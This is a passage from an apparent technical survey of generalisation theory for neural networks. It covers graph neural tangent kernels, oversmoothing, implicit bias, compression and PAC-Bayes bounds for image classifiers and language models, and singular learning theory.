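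Skip connections feed the original features into every layer. Without them, the gap between the two similarities falls from 0.26 with one hidden layer to 0.0009 with eight. In the same units, one type of skip connection keeps the gap at 0.56 even at infinite depth. Sabanayagam and colleagues conclude that skip connections eliminate oversmoothing. This is slightly too strong, because the overall similarity grows with depth, so the gap still shrinks relative to it, though much more slowly than without skip connections.

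The kernel also helps explain why GCNs without a nonlinearity do so well. For large enough r, its linear version separates the communities as well as the ReLU version or slightly better, and trained linear and ReLU GCNs performed about equally on Cora.

### What the kernel leaves out

The kernel is fixed before training, so the network never learns features. Sabanayagam and colleagues say that the kernel need not match a real network's accuracy but follows the same trends. However, the trends in the table come from S and the architecture, so they are evidence about which designs suit a graph but give little information about what a network of ordinary width learns from its labels.

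Krishnagopal and Ruiz (2023) prove in *Graph Neural Tangent Kernel* that this kernel converges as graphs from the same graphon grow, so a kernel fitted on a moderately large graph can solve the same task on a larger one.

Ayday and colleagues describe a 2026 result on graph attention networks, which learn the mixing weights in S. Before training, the outputs of a very wide GCN follow a Gaussian distribution. For an attention network's outputs to be Gaussian, it needs many attention heads (parallel sets of mixing weights) as well as great width. On random graphs of 100 nodes, the outputs of a network of width 1,000 were close to Gaussian with 100 heads but not with one. The formula for this limit helps explain why deep attention networks can avoid oversmoothing. But the Gaussian limit corresponds to training only the last layer, so it leaves out even more of the training process than the neural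 tangent kernel does.

### Oversmoothing as a regulariser

Each round of averaging multiplies each eigenvector of S, a pattern over the graph's nodes, by its eigenvalue. A pattern with eigenvalue 0.9 keeps 81% of its strength after two rounds and 3% after 32, while one with eigenvalue 0.5 keeps 25% after two rounds and almost nothing after 32. In a connected graph, only one pattern remains after many rounds, and it depends at most on the nodes' degrees. Kenta Oono and Taiji Suzuki proved in 2020 that nonlinear GCNs also lose information exponentially with depth, unless their weights are large enough to compensate for the averaging.

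Oono and Suzuki suggested that GNNs regularise themselves in this way and so suppress overfitting. A linear GCN with L rounds of averaging shows how this could work. If every node has a label and the features carry no information, gradient descent learns a pattern with eigenvalue λ at a speed proportional to λ^(2L). With two rounds, it learns a pattern with eigenvalue 0.5 sixteen times more slowly than one with eigenvalue 1. On a homophilic graph, the true labels consist mostly of smooth patterns with large eigenvalues, while random errors in the labels are spread over all patterns. If training stops early, the network has learned much of the signal and little of the noise. On a heterophilic graph, the same difference in speed delays learning the signal.

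The evidence that averaging generally protects against overfitting is weak. GNNs show double descent, so averaging does not always prevent overfitting. Averaging also only slows the fitting of noise, so a network can still fit it after long training, such as the 10,000 steps in Shi and colleagues' experiments. If smoothing were a strong regulariser, the generalisation gap should shrink as layers are added, but in Esser and colleagues' experiments it grew over the first three layers. Smoothing strong enough to prevent a network from fitting noise also prevents it from fitting the signal, so the gap is small but the accuracy is poor. A little averaging seems to help mainly because it suits homophilic graphs.

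### Which solutions gradient descent prefers

For linear models, gradient descent from zero finds the minimum-norm solution. Models that are nonlinear in their parameters can reach a different solution, even when they can compute the same functions. For example, suppose the weights w₁ and w₂ must satisfy 2w₁ + w₂ = 2. The minimum-norm solution is (0.8, 0.4). Suppose we instead write each weight as w = v² and train v₁ and v₂, starting with both weights at one millionth. Each weight then grows at a rate proportional to its size times its coefficient, so w₁ becomes much larger than w₂. Training ends near (0.9995, 0.001), which uses almost only one feature.

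Woodworth and colleagues showed in 2020 that, in models of this kind, large starting weights lead to the kernel solution and small ones to a sparse solution. The kernel approximation therefore misses a bias towards sparse solutions that could matter a good deal when only a few features are relevant.

Soudry and colleagues proved that when a linear classifier can separate the data, gradient descent on the logistic loss slowly turns the weights towards the solution with the largest margin. Lyu and Li only partly extended this result to ReLU networks without biases, because training may settle on a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin without achieving it.

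Such results link training to simplicity, which class-wide bounds do not. However, Vardi and Shamir proved that for the squared loss, even with a single ReLU unit, no function of the weights exactly describes which solution gradient descent prefers, although an approximate description exists. The preference also depends on the optimiser. Zhang and Louis found that path norms varied enormously with Adam's learning rate while the test error barely changed, so the quantity that training keeps small does not necessarily determine generalisation.

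A preference for simple functions helps only if the true labels follow a simple function, so a full explanation must include a property of the data. For GNNs, that property would have to involve the graph, the features and the labels together. Ayday and colleagues note that recent studies of how ordinary networks learn features in high dimensions have no counterpart for GNNs.

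## Bounds that reward simple solutions

A bound based on the size of the hypothesis class is the same for every function in it. We can instead fix a preference over functions before seeing the data and give each function its own bound, with small bounds for the preferred ones. If training then finds a preferred function, the bound on its error can be well below 1, even for a network with more weights than training examples.

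### Paying for the length of a description

The union bound for a finite class gives every function an equal share of the allowed failure probability δ. The shares can also be unequal. Before seeing the data, we assign each function h a share P(h), as long as all the shares add up to at most 1. We then apply Hoeffding's inequality to each function with failure probability δ·P(h). These probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every h satisfies

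R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ sqrt( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

A file format is a convenient way to assign the shares. Suppose a format chosen in advance stores h in C bits, and no valid file is the beginning of another. Coding theory shows that the shares P(h) = 2^(−C) then add up to at most 1, and the bound becomes

gap ≤ sqrt( (C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

With m = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a network that fits in 10,000 bits (about 1.2 KB) has a generalisation gap of at most 0.26. The bound reaches 1 at about 144,000 bits, or 18 KB. The number of weights affects the bound only through the size of the file, so a network with 1.2 million weights stored at 32 bits each, which takes up 38 million bits, has a bound of 16.

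Unlike Rademacher complexity, this bound distinguishes true labels from random ones. There are 2^50,000 equally likely ways to assign random two-class labels to 50,000 images. Files of at most 40,000 bits describe fewer than 2^40,001 functions, so the chance that any of them fits all the labels is below 2^(−9,999). A network that has memorised the labels therefore needs a file of about 50,000 bits, which gives a bound of 0.59, above the true gap of 0.5.

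PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to a distribution Q over weights. If small changes to the weights hardly affect the training error, we don't need to store the weights precisely, and the divergence KL(Q‖P) from the prior P measures only the precision needed to keep the training error low.

### Handwritten digits

Dziugaite and Roy used this in 2017 to compute what they believed were the first bounds below 1 for trained networks with more weights than examples. They took networks trained on a two-class version of MNIST, replaced each weight with a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and variance, and used gradient descent to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound itself. This widens each distribution until the extra training error outweighs the reduction in divergence. They centred the prior on the random starting weights instead of on zero, which is allowed because those weights don't depend on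 the data.

For the network with 600 hidden units, the divergence was 5,144. McAllester's inequality would give a bound of about 24% on the test error. Dziugaite and Roy used a version that is tighter when the training error is low, and got 16.1%. The randomised network's test error was about 3.4%, and the original network's was 1.8%. With random labels, the divergence was 201,131 and the bound was vacuous.

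Across six architectures, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. The bound was 17.0% for the smallest network and 22.3% for the largest, which had seven times as many weights. The bound therefore still grows with network size, but far more slowly than a VC bound.

### Compressed image classifiers

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, applied standard compression methods to trained networks. They removed 67% of the weights of MobileNet, a small convolutional network, rounded the rest to a short list of values, and reduced the file to 452 KB. Allowing for the network's tolerance of noise in its weights reduced the effective size to 350 KB. The resulting bound on ImageNet error was 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing among the 1,000 categories. The compressed network misclassified 35% of its training images. The square-root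 formula above would give a bound of over 120%, so they needed a sharper inequality. On MNIST with all ten digits, they got a bound of 46%.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made networks compressible during training. They wrote the weights as a random starting point plus a fixed random matrix multiplied by a short vector, and trained only the vector. A random seed reproduces the starting point and the matrix, so only the vector has to be stored. For CIFAR-10 the vector had 3,500 entries, each rounded to one of seven values, and took up 1.2 KB.

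| Dataset | Compressed size | Bound, random start | Bound, pretrained start | Bound, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 28.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 81.3% | 44.4% |

The sizes are for the network trained from a random start. The other network started from weights already trained on a different dataset, so its file stores only the changes to those weights.

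The bounds in the last column are the most impressive, but they explain the least. For CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on 80% of the training images and used it as the centre of the prior. Their best bound came from leaving that network unchanged, so it amounts to measuring the error on the other 10,000 images. As they point out, such a bound does not explain why training on the first 80% worked.

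They also tested whether compressed size reflects the structure of the data. A convolutional network needed a shorter description for CIFAR-10 than a fully connected network that also had 500,000 weights. When they shuffled the pixels, the convolutional network had the worse bound. When they shuffled the labels, every bound was 100%. Unlike parameter counts, the bounds can therefore account for differences between architectures on the same data.

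More recent work relaxes some of these conditions. *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) trains the prior on the data with differential privacy, which limits how much the result can reveal about any one example. It obtains bounds below 1 for overparameterised networks on MNIST without a special parametrisation. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the error in terms of how far the weights move from their starting values, and avoids a factor in earlier bounds that grows with the square root of the width.

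### Language models

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) treated each training document as one example. They trained a heavily compressed version of the 124-million-weight GPT-2 and bounded its error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) at 96.4%. This is below the 99.99% error of random guessing, but the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. Its loss on new text was 10.5 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the same architecture trained normally.

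*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts each token, instead of each document, as a training example. The tokens in a document are not independent, but a version of Hoeffding's inequality for sequences still applies. With so many more examples, rounding the weights of ordinary pretrained models to a few bits each was enough to give non-vacuous bounds.

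| Model | Weights | Tokens | Bound on next-token error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 9 billion | 74.8% |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 9 billion | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 1.2 trillion | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 70 billion | 1.2 trillion | 58.3% |

At two bits per weight, the formula adds about 6 percentage points to the error of the 7-billion-weight model and 20 points to the error of the larger one. These models write good text, but they have far fewer weights than training tokens, so the bounds do not explain overparameterised learning. The guarantee also covers only new next tokens after contexts that appeared in the training text.

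*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) improves the inequality by using the variance of the loss. It considers models with one weight for every 20 training tokens, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. For a typical model stored at three bits per weight, the bound on the gap is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Adding the training loss of about 2 gives a total of about 3.8, compared with about 11 for guessing. The bound improves as the model and dataset grow together, because the variance and the loss added by rounding the weights both shrink. However, the largest term depends on the number of bits per weight, so it shrinks only if larger models also compress better.

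### Wilson's argument

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of these compression papers, argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that such bounds already explain what theorists found puzzling about deep networks. In his view, there is no need to restrict the hypothesis class if a very flexible class is combined with what he calls a soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions that doesn't rule out the others.

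His main example is a degree-150 polynomial with a penalty on each term that grows with its power. If the data lie on a line, the model fits a line using only the low powers. If the data are pure noise, it uses the high powers to fit them exactly. Much like the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, it can memorise noise but doesn't when a simpler fit is available. A compression bound is small for the linear data and vacuous for the noise.

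To explain double descent, Wilson points to effective dimensionality, the number of weight directions that the data determine. This number rises until the model can fit the training data exactly, then falls as the model grows further. He suggests that larger networks have proportionally more weight settings that are insensitive to small changes and therefore compressible, so training finds them more easily. As evidence that stochastic gradient descent is not essential, he cites experiments in which networks generalised competitively after researchers drew random weights until the training loss was low. Lotfi and colleagues' 2022 bounds support this, since a ResNet-18 trained on all the images at once had a bound of 75.3%, against 74.7% with small random batches.

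Wilson is right that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity are not the only classical tools, and that a measure of simplicity can distinguish real labels from random ones. But the numerical results do not fully support the stronger claim that the bounds account for benign overfitting and double descent.

Consider a network that fits 50,000 two-class labels exactly when 20% of them are wrong. The wrong labels are random, so by Shannon's coding theorem the compressed file needs at least 0.72 bits per label on average. The square-root formula gives a bound of at least 0.50, and the sharper inequality gives at least 0.39. The best possible test error on equally noisy labels is 0.20. A compression bound can at best show that such a network beats guessing. It can't show that the overfitting is harmless, as Bartlett and colleagues proved it can be in linear regression.

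The evidence on double descent is also mixed. Lotfi and colleagues' 2022 bounds follow the second descent only "under select conditions", with the length of the trained vector fixed at 35,000. When they chose the best length for each network on CIFAR-10, the network with the best bound had only slightly more weights than there were training images, and wider networks had worse bounds. In the 2023 study of language models, the bound on the loss fell only from 12.12 to 12.01 bits as GPT-2 grew from 124 million to 849 million weights, and the bound on next-token error didn't improve. For the LLaMA2 models, the bound got worse as the models grew.

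### Which network, and why it is simple

A compression bound covers the compressed network, not the original. On CIFAR-10, the square-root formula adds about 26 percentage points to the training error for a 1.2 KB file, so a bound of 58.2% suggests that the compressed network misclassifies about a third of its training images. An ordinary network misclassifies almost none. Dziugaite and Roy's bound also covers a modified network, one that draws its weights at random for each prediction.

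Wilson replies that PAC-Bayes also applies to a fixed network, that networks trained in a random subspace often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that the newer bounds for language models need only rounding. This answer is good for language models but weaker for image classifiers, where the tightest bounds still come from unusual training. *Compression based bound for non-compressed network* (2019) tries to extend the guarantee to the original network. Nagarajan and Kolter's flipped-noise example shows that this can't always succeed.

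The bounds show that a compressible network with low training error will generalise, but they don't explain why training finds one or why photographs and text have compressible labels. Lotfi and colleagues don't claim the converse, so a network that doesn't compress may still generalise well.

### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory offers a different measure of simplicity, based on how much of the space of weights gives nearly the lowest possible loss. Let V(ε) be the share of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient.

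If the loss is w², it is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is a sum of p such squares, one per weight, λ = p/2. If the loss is (w₁w₂)², either weight can be far from zero as long as the other is close to it, so λ is 1/2 instead of the 1 that w₁² + w₂² would give. If the loss is w⁴, λ is 1/4. Neural networks have many such degenerate directions, because different weights can compute the same function, so λ can be far below p/2.

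In a PAC-Bayes bound, if Q is the prior P restricted to weights whose loss is within 1/m of the minimum, then KL(Q‖P) = −ln V(1/m), which is about λ ln m. Watanabe proved that for Bayesian prediction, which averages over all weights in proportion to how well they fit the data, the expected loss exceeds the minimum by about λ/m when m is large. For 1.2 million weights and 50,000 images, this excess would be 12 nats per image if λ = p/2, which is far worse than guessing, and 0.02 nats if λ were 1,000.

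Supporters think this explains why large networks generalise, because the relevant complexity is λ rather than the number of weights. Edmund Lau, Daniel Murfet and colleagues have developed a way to estimate a local version of λ by sampling weights near those of a trained network.

Critics object that the theorem describes the limit of unlimited data for a fixed model. In that limit, classical theory already guarantees that any method that minimises training error in a class of finite VC dimension will generalise, whatever λ is. The puzzle is why models generalise from training sets small enough for their inductive bias to matter. Supporters can answer that classical bounds don't explain generalisation at realistic sizes either. But this doesn't show that λ/m is accurate at those sizes, because the theorem doesn't bound the terms it omits.

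Another objection is that λ depends on how the weights encode functions. One could design an architecture in which a bizarre function occupies a large volume of weights and so has a small λ. A small λ helps explain good generalisation only if the functions with a large volume also suit real data. The theory linking λ to generalisation also assumes Bayesian averaging, whereas networks train by gradient descent. At present λ is more useful as a measure of how degenerate a solution is than as a guarantee about its error.

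### Graph neural networks

Nobody appears to have published a compression bound below 1 for a trained GNN. The smallest PAC-Bayes bound that Liao and colleagues computed is about 4,700. *Generalization of Graph Neural Networks through the Lens of Homomorphism* (2024) calls earlier GNN bounds mostly vacuous and proposes bounds that it describes as non-vacuous. These depend on the entropy of graph homomorphisms, which are mappings from one graph to another that keep linked nodes linked, rather than on the length of a description of the network.

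The small size of graph datasets is a serious obstacle for compression bounds. With the 4,500 training graphs of COLLAB, the bound on the gap is below 1 only if the network fits in about 13,000 bits, which is a fifth of a bit for each of the roughly 64,000 weights in Liao and colleagues' network. A bound of 0.3 would require compressing the network to about 1,160 bits. For Cora with 140 labels, a bound of 0.3 allows only 32 bits, the size of a single weight at standard precision.

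We can avoid this when labelling the nodes of one graph, because the preference over functions can depend on everything except the labels. Suppose we train a GNN on Cora's links and features, without using any topics, and use it to sort the papers into seven groups. To predict whether a paper belongs to a chosen topic, we only need to pick "yes" or "no" for each group, which takes 7 bits. The formula still applies, since Hoeffding's inequality also holds for sampling without replacement, and it limits the gap between the error on all the papers and the error on the 140 labelled ones to 0.17. If the predictions were wrong on 10% of the labelled papers, the bound on the error for all the papers would be 27%, slightly better than the 30% or so from always answering "no" for the largest topic.
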